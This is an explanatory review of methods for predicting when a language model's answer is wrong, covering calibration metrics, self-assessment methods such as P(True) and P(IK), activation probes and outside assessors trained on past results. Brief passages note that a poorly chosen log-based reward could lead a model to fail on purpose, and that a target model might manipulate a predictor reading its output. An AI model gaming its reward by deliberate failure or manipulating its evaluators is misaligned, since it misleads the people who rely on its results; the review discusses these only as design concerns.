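# Predicting when a language model will be wrong: outside predictors and the model's own self-assessment

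## What is predicted, at what moment, and from whose information

Correctness prediction means estimating the probability that a language model's answer to a particular question is right. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader who does not know the subject often cannot tell them apart. An estimate helps the people running the model decide whether to show an answer, withhold it, look up sources first, or pass the question to a stronger model or a human. The research goes under several overlapping names, including uncertainty quantification, confidence calibration and AI predictability.

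The *target model* is the model whose correctness is being predicted. Researchers ask it many questions and grade each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong against a reference answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) graded trivia answers by comparing strings of text. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used a rule-based checker for mathematics, and *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model that could see the reference answer. The predictor must work without the reference answer because, as *100 instances is all you need* (2024) points out, a user who already had the right answer would have no reason to ask the model. The predictor gives each question a number, and researchers compare these numbers with the grades.

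### Ranking and calibration

Confidence scores can be judged separately on how well they match the rate of correct answers and how well they distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If a model answers 7 questions in 10 correctly and says "70%" every time, its *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers, is zero. But its scores don't help identify the three mistakes. The usual measure of that ability is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

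Another model, also right 7 times in 10, might give its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong ones 95%. Every right answer then ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the model's average confidence is 97.8%, about 28 points above its accuracy of 70%. A user who had learned to distrust anything below 97% would catch every mistake, while one who took "95%" at face value would accept all three wrong answers.

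Overconfidence of this kind is easier to fix than poor ranking. A developer can use some graded answers to fit a mapping from stated confidence to observed accuracy, which would raise the 99% to nearly 100% and lower the 95% to nearly zero. But no mapping can separate right answers from wrong ones if they all have the same stated confidence of 70%. Xiao and colleagues fitted such a mapping for a predictor trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. On trivia questions, the predictor's AUROC was 0.896 but its calibration error was 0.105. After they fitted the mapping on 5% of the trivia data, the calibration error fell to 0.031 and the AUROC did not change.

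To compute the calibration error, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence, then average the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each gap by the size of its bin. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER* that a model which always reports its average accuracy looks well calibrated on this measure but gives no information about which answers are wrong. Many papers add the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between confidence and grade, which mixes ranking with calibration; lower is better. This score can also favor the less useful model. In the example above, the constant 70% gets a Brier score of 0.21, while the perfectly ranked but overconfident model gets 0.27. Real models can also do badly at both ranking and calibration. When Ni and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for its confidence on 500 mathematics problems, its confidence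 averaged 99.5% but it solved 79.8% of them, and the AUROC was 0.566.

A common use of these estimates is *abstention*, which means withholding an answer or passing the question to someone else when the chance of being right is too low. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. With a cut-off at 97%, the overconfident model in the example has 70% coverage and 0% risk. The model that always estimates 70% will, at any cut-off, either answer every question, with 30% risk, or answer none.

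### Before the answer and after it

A predictor can do its work at two moments. Before the target model has written anything, the quantity to estimate is

P(correct | question),

the chance that the model will get this question right. Once an answer exists, the quantity becomes

P(correct | question, answer),

the chance that this particular answer is right. Finlay and colleagues trained models to state both, one number before reasoning and another after answering, and describe them as "not two copies of the same scalar". Each number had its own training target. The model made several attempts at each question. The early number had to match the share of attempts that succeeded, and the late number had to match the grade of the one attempt it followed. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, draw the same line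 between a score for a query and a score for a query and its answer together.

It makes sense to predict how often a model will answer a question correctly, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose a model succeeds on six attempts in ten at every question in a test. The best possible estimate in advance is 60% for every question, which has no calibration error but an AUROC of only 0.5, because right and wrong attempts receive the same score. A predictor that read the answers and knew the subject could reach an AUROC of 1 on the same attempts. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by turning the randomness off, but even then a predictor that sees the answer has more information.

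A model can also have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks integers at random.

Correctness is easier to predict when the predictor can see the answer as well as the question. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B answered MMLU questions correctly, and varied what the predictor could read. The AUROC was 0.735 with the question alone, 0.810 with the letter of the chosen option added, and 0.857 with the full written response. The letter helps because the predictor knows something about the subject and can check the choice, so the score partly measures the predictor's own knowledge. The full response adds clues in how the model worded and explained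 its answer. The gain from seeing the full response was the same with larger models. When Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B, the AUROC rose from 0.753 with questions alone to 0.875 with responses.

Predictions based on information from the target model were also better after the answer than before it. Ni and colleagues trained small networks on a model's internal states and got 0.785 before the answer and 0.884 after it on mathematics, and 0.650 and 0.725 on factual questions. They caution that the early and late versions also differed in training target and in how the internal states were collected, so the answer may not account for the whole gap. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering. On mathematics, their average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. For five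 open models, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.62.

A predictor that scores 0.86 after reading answers is not necessarily better than one that scores 0.78 from questions alone, because predicting errors is usually easier once the answer is available. The early estimate, made from the question alone, is faster. In a timing test by Ni and colleagues on eight mathematics problems, it took about 39 milliseconds on average, while the late estimate took 58 seconds because the model first had to write out its solution. Choosing between models before generating an answer requires an early estimate.

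### Whose information, and who turns it into an estimate

Sources of confidence differ in the information they use. All of them have access to the question. *Text-only access* adds what the target model writes. *Logit access* adds the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or word fragment). *White-box access* adds the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and its weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training.

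They also differ in who makes the estimate. The target model can make it, which is *self-assessment*, or a separate predictor can make it after learning from labelled results, which are past questions with a record of whether the target model got them right. The two distinctions are independent, and the main methods combine them as follows.

| Source | Moment | What it reads | Who makes the estimate |
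|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Before | The question | A separate predictor, trained on labelled results |
| Correctness model | After | The question and the answer text | A separate predictor, trained on labelled results |
| Verbalised confidence | Before or after | The confidence the model states in its text | The target model |
| P(True) | After | Token probabilities | The target model |
| P(IK) | Before | Activations, through an added output | The target model, fine-tuned on its own labelled results |
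| Sampling consistency | After several answers | The text of those answers | The target model's answers, by a count of agreement |
| Pre-generation probe | Before | Activations on the question | A separate small classifier, trained on labelled results |

An *assessor*, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses features of the question to predict whether the target model will succeed, without running that model. One version, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), gives a standard statistical classifier ratings of each question on 18 kinds of demand, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, allowing assessors to read the model's activations on the question but not its output. The narrower, question-only sense distinguishes assessors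 from probes, which read activations. A *correctness model* also reads the answer. Xiao and colleagues call theirs "answerless" when they remove the answer, which makes it an assessor in the narrower sense.

*Verbalised confidence* requires only a prompt. Before the model answers, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tells it, "Do not solve it at all, simply reflect on your confidence". A companion prompt gives the model its own answer and asks for the probability that it is correct. *LLM Microscope* (2025) likewise asks for a score from 0 to 100 with and without an answer. Both forms are called verbalised confidence, although they estimate different things.

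Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and P(IK). For *P(True)*, a prompt shows the model a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. In the version that Ni and colleagues use, the estimate is

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")),

where each p is the probability of that word coming next. *P(IK)*, the "probability that I know", concerns the question alone and takes training. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were right, the training data held 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model, together with an extra output, to predict the label.

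*Sampling consistency* is how often repeated answers to the same question agree. Measuring it requires no labelled results and no access beyond text, but it does require several answers per question (ten in the tests by Ni and colleagues). High agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model that makes the same mistake all ten times also gets the highest consistency score.

The *pre-generation probe* uses activations from inside the target model, but interpreting them requires labelled results from outside, which the model never sees. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues record the activations at the last token of the question, average them separately over the questions the model got right and those it got wrong, and use the line between the two averages as a scale. A new question's position on that scale is its score, which ranks questions but is not a probability until someone calibrates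 it. P(IK) is similar, except that its training changes the model itself.

A probe may beat verbalised confidence because activations hold information the model fails to put into words, or only because the probe learned from thousands of graded examples and the prompt included none. A fairer test also compares the probe with an assessor trained on the same labels, which isolates what the activations add to the information in the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues run both comparisons, but many papers compare the probe only with verbalised confidence.

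### Where the three positions divide

Some researchers argue that the target model can assess its own answers well. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that self-evaluation improves with model size. They suggest that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Methods such as P(True) also work without graded results from the task.

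The case for outside predictors begins with evidence that a model is generally no better at predicting its own correctness than an unrelated model is. According to Xiao and colleagues, who report this finding, good prediction depends on exposure to a record of past successes and failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a predictor that never reads the target model's output is harder for that model to manipulate, and can avoid running the model on questions it will predictably fail.

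Researchers who work with probes accept that predictors need labelled results, but want to train them on the model's activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that a probe trained on trivia carried over to other factual topics better than either an assessor or verbalised confidence did. They take this as evidence that the activations contain a signal absent from the question's text. The probe did not carry over to mathematical word problems.

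The underlying dispute is whether models have *privileged knowledge*, meaning information about their own correctness that an outside observer cannot recover from the question, or from the question and answer. If they have none, a well-informed outside predictor can replace self-assessment. If they have some, it must still improve predictions of failure, on new questions and new models as well as familiar ones. Researchers also disagree about *blind spots*, sets of questions that the model gets wrong and for which its confidence source does not flag the error, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the means to doubt its answer. Access limits the choice of method because a customer who sees only text cannot train a probe, however good probes are. In medicine or law, where a confident mistake can do real harm, it remains open whether a model should withhold answers based on its own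 estimate.

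## The case for asking the model itself

An answer's correctness depends on whether the model had learned the fact, whether it retrieved that fact or a similar one, and whether it got each step of a calculation right. Supporters of self-assessment argue that the best evidence about an answer should therefore lie in the model that wrote it. For example, two questions about minor historical figures can look equally obscure to an outsider even when the model's training data covered one figure at length and never mentioned the other.

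Self-assessment is also convenient. Its simplest forms need no second predictor or graded answers, and they give an estimate for any question the model can read, including kinds of question that nobody has tested. The estimate can also change with the material in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and its P(IK), the estimated probability that it knows the answer, was 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the P(IK) training had used only questions without added material.

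### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced both measures in a study of models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the weights a model learns). Most of the tests used models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants. The large models' good calibration on multiple-choice questions depended on having specific options to compare. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse. A model could choose sensibly among listed options and still be poor at judging a single answer by itself.

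P(True) tests that second ability by giving the model a single answer to judge. The researchers tried it on trivia, arithmetic, passage completion, mathematical word problems and programming. Answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be correct were right far more often than its answers overall.

The result depended on the prompt. With no worked examples, P(True) was near 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Putting twenty examples in the prompt improved the calibration, but improved the ranking less. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and long worked solutions.

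P(IK) takes more work to set up because it requires training. Kadavath and colleagues tested how well that training carried over to new tasks by training one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, passage completion and Python programming. The table shows each version's AUROC for the largest model.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
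| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of what the model learned from trivia carried over to every other task, but on three of the four it ranked questions much less accurately than on trivia. Calibration suffered more. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for the version that had seen arithmetic. On passage completion, it gave low scores to nearly everything, including questions the model could answer. Training on more tasks improved the ranking on word problems, which neither version had seen, but made the model overconfident on them instead of underconfident. The model can therefore give a P(IK) for every new question, but on unfamiliar kinds of questions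 it is doubtful that P(IK) is useful as a probability. It is also unclear how much P(IK) reflects the model itself rather than the general difficulty of the question.

### Asking without training

Three methods work without modifying the model. *Verbalised confidence*, which means prompting the model for a numerical confidence rating, is the simplest because it works through any chat interface. But the model generates that number as ordinary text, and the procedure does not ensure that it reflects the probabilities the model computed while choosing its answer.

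Those probabilities also depend on how the answer is worded. A model might be certain that the first US president was Washington and still divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and "General George Washington". Each version then has a low probability, and longer answers tend to have even lower ones. *P(True)* avoids this by turning the judgement into a choice between two short outputs, "True" and "False". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.54 and 0.06, with the rest spread over other words, P(True) is 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%. Careful implementations first add up the probabilities of each word's variants, such as "true" and "TRUE".

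*Sampling consistency* gives a coarser score. If three extra answers are compared with the first, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which leaves many ties. For longer answers, a second model has to judge which ones mean the same thing, and checking every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons. The method also needs some randomness in how the model picks words, because a model that always picks the most probable word will give the same answer every time.

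Researchers disagree about how well such methods work. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) removed the answer options from MMLU, so that models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families had to write their own answers. P(True) and verbalised confidence were no better calibrated in the more accurate models, and only slightly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The best prompted model was still much worse at this ranking than the weakest model that the researchers fine-tuned to estimate its own correctness. Part of the disagreement with Kadavath and colleagues comes from the prompts, which contained no worked examples of graded answers.

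Kapoor and colleagues also give a reason to expect poor results from prompting. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and most people are badly calibrated on subjects they don't know well, so a model that imitated them perfectly would reproduce their overconfidence.

### Teaching a model what it does not know

Kapoor and colleagues collected about 20,000 of a model's answers, graded them, and trained the model to predict the grades. On multiple-choice questions, a small classifier on top of the unchanged model was enough to beat prompting. For written answers, they also had to add a small set of weights to adjust the model's internal processing. About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions reduced the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% and hardly changed the AUROC.

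It was less clear what the model had learned. Kapoor and colleagues compare the problem to judging a friend who speaks many languages. A listener who knows none of them could recognise each language by its sound and look up how often the friend had made mistakes in it, while a listener who had learned the languages could hear the mistakes.

To test whether the model had learned to judge answers or only to recognize difficult topics, the researchers kept the questions and grades in the training data but replaced every answer with a wrong one, so that only the link between a question and its grade remained. A model trained this way performed surprisingly well, about as well as the small classifier, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. The model trained on the real answers had therefore learned something about answers as well as about difficult topics. What it learned may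 not be specific to its own answers, since Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did.

The researchers also tested whether people use such estimates, in a small study with 181 participants. Participants took a multiple-choice exam with a model's answers and confidence scores beside the questions. They followed the model more when a calibrated score was high and less when it was low, and they generally ignored randomly generated scores. Mainly the weakest participants benefited, and average accuracy changed little.

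A different approach puts a price on confidence while the model is learning to answer. Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by rewarding right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. A lucky guess then earns as much as a certain answer, and admitting ignorance earns no more than a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to

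reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. A wrong answer at 90% confidence now costs 0.81, while a wrong answer at 10% costs only 0.01.

The formula has to encourage honest confidence without giving the model a reason to answer badly. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

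which is highest when q equals p. An honest model therefore earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every scoring rule has this second property. If the penalty used the logarithm of the stated probability, an answer with a 50% chance, honestly reported, would earn about −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better to fail on purpose.

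Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. The table compares the results on HotpotQA with averages over six other sets of questions.

| Method | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
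|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward that prices confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the new reward, the model's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, slightly below the 63.0% it reached with the ordinary reward. The separate classifier in the table was trained from the same Qwen model on graded solutions to predict correctness. It did nearly as well as the model's own estimates on familiar questions but worse on new ones, which is some of the best evidence for having the model that answers also estimate whether it is right. Damani and colleagues offer possible reasons, including that the model can reuse what it computed while solving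 the problem, but they did not test these separately.

Even after this improvement, the calibration error of 0.21 on new tasks is large. Missing paragraphs are also a visible cause of uncertainty, and many real questions have no such visible cause. On HotpotQA itself, the token probability of the answer was slightly better than the trained confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### Confidence inside the model

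Models might have learned to state a confidence that plays no part in how they behave. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the researchers recorded the adjusted probability of the option it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, which was not to answer. The prompt warned the model that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

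The confidence recorded in the first round predicted which questions the model would decline in the second. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The researchers also measured each question's difficulty over 20 runs, its topic, and how easily a search could find relevant material. None of these had more than about a quarter of the effect of confidence in any comparison, and most had about a tenth.

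To test for a causal effect, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They took the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted a scaled version of that difference while the model read new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. However, the researchers had defined high confidence as a large gap between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the difference they used partly reflected the decision whether to abstain, as well as any confidence that led to it.

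In a final test, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which the researchers varied. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't switch from answering to abstaining at the confidence level requested. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the original wording, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

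A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer and still decide badly. When GPT-4o could abstain freely, it declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% on the full set. Per 1,000 questions, abstaining avoided 229 wrong answers but also lost 337 right ones. On separate calibration questions, the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If that held for the test questions, applying a cut-off to those probabilities could have removed far more errors while leaving the same number of questions answered.

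If confidence were only the strength with which a model produced its answer, it would give the model little basis for noticing a mistake, since a model that always picks its most probable output has already rated that output highest. Detecting an error seems to require a second evaluation that can disagree with the first. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for one in a companion experiment, reported in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, recorded its stated confidence, and then asked it to judge each answer and try again.

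Stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally good at predicting whether the answer was right, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. Among wrong answers, however, token probabilities did no better than chance at predicting which ones the model itself would reject (0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737. The activations at the line break just after the answer reached 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of outward signals. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at that position recovered much of the model's ability to detect errors.

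These results support the claim that the model evaluates its answer separately from producing it, and that its stated confidence expresses only part of that evaluation. But the evaluation often misses errors. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, though it was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied. A second attempt raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 79.2%.

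### Testing the reports

A model's stated confidence helps someone decide whether to trust an answer only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. On short factual questions, the confidence stated by recent models can do this well without special training. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave the same trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. When a second prompt asked each model for the probability that its answer was true, the AUROCs were 0.920 and 0.959. Measuring confidence by whether three further answers agreed with the first did worse, at 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models repeated some of their mistakes every time.

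The sample was small. After the researchers corrected the grading, 99 questions remained, with nine errors by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet, so moving a single wrong answer in the ranking could change the AUROC by up to 0.11 for DeepSeek or 0.13 for Sonnet. The correction mattered because a confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. DeepSeek had seemed to make 14 errors, but the automatic grader had rejected four acceptable answers, and a fifth answer concerned a disputed fact.

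Meyer and colleagues also kept each answer fixed and changed only the wording of the confidence question. For example, they asked for the chance that the answer was wrong, which should equal 100% minus the chance that it was right. The rewording moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% confidence cut-off, so a system that withheld answers below 80% would have shown those answers under one prompt and hidden them under another.

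Checking an answer with P(True) takes an extra step, which is worthwhile only if it improves on the probabilities the model has already computed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares the two methods on five open models with at most 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.555 with the average token probability of its answer to 0.886 with P(True). On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the AUROC for the same model rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and for TinyLlama-1.1B it fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so far below 0.5 that TinyLlama tended to give its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones.

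Phalod's largest gain also depends on a weak baseline, since 0.555 is barely better than chance. Another score that needs no extra computation, the total log-probability of the answer without averaging over its length, was often the better practical choice. The contrast between the two sets of questions may be because checking can catch a slip in reasoning, but a model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it when asked to check. As Phalod notes, two benchmarks are not enough to establish this.

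The most negative result comes from a very narrow task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each to its author: a man of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. The youngest author wrote the most formal answer, so the obvious clues were misleading. Average confidence ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each model stayed fairly close to its own average. Stated confidence was therefore a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when right, and only slightly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when wrong.

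A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average without indicating which answers are right. When the models were given the texts without any description of their source, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time and reported 64% confidence on average. Yet across the matching tests, its confidence had no detectable relation to whether a particular match was right. This shows that a model can report a plausible confidence level with almost no basis for it. Lee describes the work as a case study, and three texts chosen to mislead cannot show how these models behave on ordinary questions.

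### Reasoning models and the meaning of self-knowledge

Reasoning models may be better at assessing themselves, because they can attempt a problem before they state their confidence. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven open models to predict, before answering, whether another model would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions covered medicine, factual knowledge, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university exams. Reasoning models often predicted their grades better than the others did, while the smaller models typically did no better than random guessing.

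The models also differed in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attempt. Part of the skill also comes from knowing the usual grade. Ashley and colleagues gave the models a "report card" showing each model's most common grade on each set of questions, and the predictions of many small models improved sharply. The report card drew on past results, so this version of the method is not pure self-assessment.

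Reasoning alone is not enough to make a model's self-assessment reliable either. The Qwen model that Damani and colleagues trained with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward also reasoned before it answered, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The same model did much better when its training rewarded accurate confidence. Phalod found that P(True) made the ranking worse on both sets of questions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the one reasoning model in those tests. The model had to give its verdict in the next word and could not work through the problem first, so this result is compatible with the idea that attempting the problem is what helps.

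If the attempt explains the improvement, "self-knowledge" is a misleading name for it. A model that works out an answer, finds that two methods disagree and reports 40% confidence has learned something about the problem without needing any special view of its own abilities. Another model of equal skill could have done the same work and reached the same estimate. The estimate is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust the answer, but it should be grouped with estimates made after answering, even if the model states it before the answer. It also lacks much of the advantage of an early estimate, because the model must do most of the work of answering before anyone learns whether to give it the question.

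## The case for an outside predictor trained on past results

An outside predictor can judge the problem itself and also use a record of how the target model did on earlier questions. The model normally answers without that record, even if its developer has graded thousands of its answers. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with human forecasters, who write down their predictions, check them later and correct their habitual errors.

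An outside predictor can work because a model's mistakes follow patterns. If a model has failed most questions that need long chains of arithmetic, it will probably fail the next one. The predictor needs only a description of the question and a record of the model's results on similar ones, so there is no need to ask the model or look inside it. An insurer does much the same when it estimates a driver's risk of an accident from age and past claims.

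A customer or regulator can also build a separate predictor from questions and grades alone, without the target model's weights. They can test it on new questions, and correct or replace it without changing the target model.

People find these patterns hard to spot unaided. In an online test that the researcher Nicholas Carlini published in 2024, people were only marginally better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance, according to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Published test scores help little, because they are averages. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of a set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that figure has to give every problem the same 79.8% chance of being solved, which results in an AUROC of 0.5.

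### From test scores to assessors

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed keeping the individual results and training a second model on them. This second model is the assessor, which they wrote as

R̂(r | π, μ),

where π describes the AI system, μ describes the problem, and r is the result. For a question that is either right or wrong, the assessor estimates the probability that r = 1. Training a model on its own test questions is normally a serious mistake, because it spoils the test. Here only the assessor learns from the test results. The article was a proposal and not an experiment, and it recommended that every deployed AI system come with its own assessor.

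The idea resembles a much older method from educational testing called *item response theory*. In its simplest form, a person with ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of success on a question of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 4. The method infers difficulty from which models got the question right, so it can't rate a question that no model has tried. Martínez-Plumed, Falcón and colleagues (2022), in *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, showed that ordinary regression methods can estimate how difficult such questions are for AI systems. But a single difficulty score ranks questions in the same order for every model, whereas an assessor can learn that one model often gets dates wrong and another units of measurement.

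### Rejecting questions before running the model

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built what they believed was the first assessor for language models. The language models' task was data wrangling, which means converting dates, phone numbers, names and similar entries into a standard format. The researchers had about 232,000 graded answers from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. Each prompt contained zero to ten worked examples of the conversion.

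The assessor was a *random forest* of 100 decision trees. Each tree makes a prediction by applying a series of simple tests to a case, and the forest combines the predictions. The assessor received 54 yes-or-no features for each entry in the prompt, rather than the text itself. These included whether the entry contained an @ sign or began with a digit. It also received a few facts about the target model, such as its size.

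This crude description was nearly as informative as GPT-3's own confidence, measured as the probability it gave its answer. Across the four sizes, the assessor had an AUROC of 0.916 and GPT-3's probabilities had 0.929. The gap was wider for the largest GPT-3 model, at 0.917 against 0.944. The assessor's Brier score was also worse, at 0.135 against 0.110, but about three quarters of that difference came from calibration, which a developer can correct afterwards. The assessor made its estimate before GPT-3 answered, when GPT-3's own probabilities were not yet available.

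The test was easier than most. In earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite, the largest GPT-3 was right 56% of the time with one worked example and almost 90% with ten. The assessor could infer the number of examples from its inputs, so some of its high AUROC probably came from recognising short prompts.

The researchers then used the assessor to withhold any GPT-3 prompt with an estimated chance of success below 1%. The table shows what happened to the test prompts.

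| Decision | GPT-3 wrong | GPT-3 right |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 5,114 | 226 |
| Sent to GPT-3 | 6,004 | 13,481 |

The rule avoided 46% of the wrong answers and lost fewer than 2% of the right ones. It also saved more than a fifth of the runs, using roughly 1,450 simple comparisons per prompt. However, GPT-3 would have been right on 4.2% of the withheld prompts, more than four times the rate the assessor's estimates implied, and 31% of the answers it did give were wrong. This cut-off works well for saving computation, but a user would need a much stricter one to rely on the answers.

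Zhou and colleagues also removed inputs to see which ones mattered. With neither the target model's name nor its size, the AUROC was about 0.87, and adding either one raised it to at least 0.91. Much of the predictive information therefore came from the prompt, even though the target models ranged from 2 million to 175 billion parameters. They suspect that different models mostly solve the same prompts.

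### Building an assessor

A developer first gives the target model questions with known answers and grades its responses, then converts each question into a form a classifier can use. Zhou and colleagues designed their 54 features for data wrangling, and these would be of little use for a question on medieval history. A more general choice is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model or similar tool computes from a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The developer can also fine-tune a language model to read the question and predict the grade directly, or have a language model rate the level of various skills the question requires.

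Fitting the assessor means choosing the classifier h that minimises

Σ ℓ(h(f(pᵢ)), zᵢ),

where pᵢ is a question, f(pᵢ) is its numerical description, zᵢ is 1 if the target model got it right and 0 if not, and ℓ is a penalty for a poor prediction. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If the target model gets a question wrong, an assessor that gave it a 90% chance of success pays 2.30, and one that gave it 60% pays 0.92.

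Finally, the developer tests the assessor on questions that were not used to fit it. When the record covers several models, the same question could end up in both the training and test data. For example, the training data might show that a small model failed to convert a particular date, and the assessor might then have to predict whether a larger model converted the same date. It could do well by remembering that this date is hard, which would not help with a new one. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept all the results for a question on the same side of the split. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) does the same, with 70% of questions for training and 30% for testing.

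A random split like this measures performance only on familiar kinds of question, because the training and test questions come from the same sources. To measure performance on unfamiliar kinds, researchers have to withhold an entire task or benchmark (a published collection of test questions) from training.

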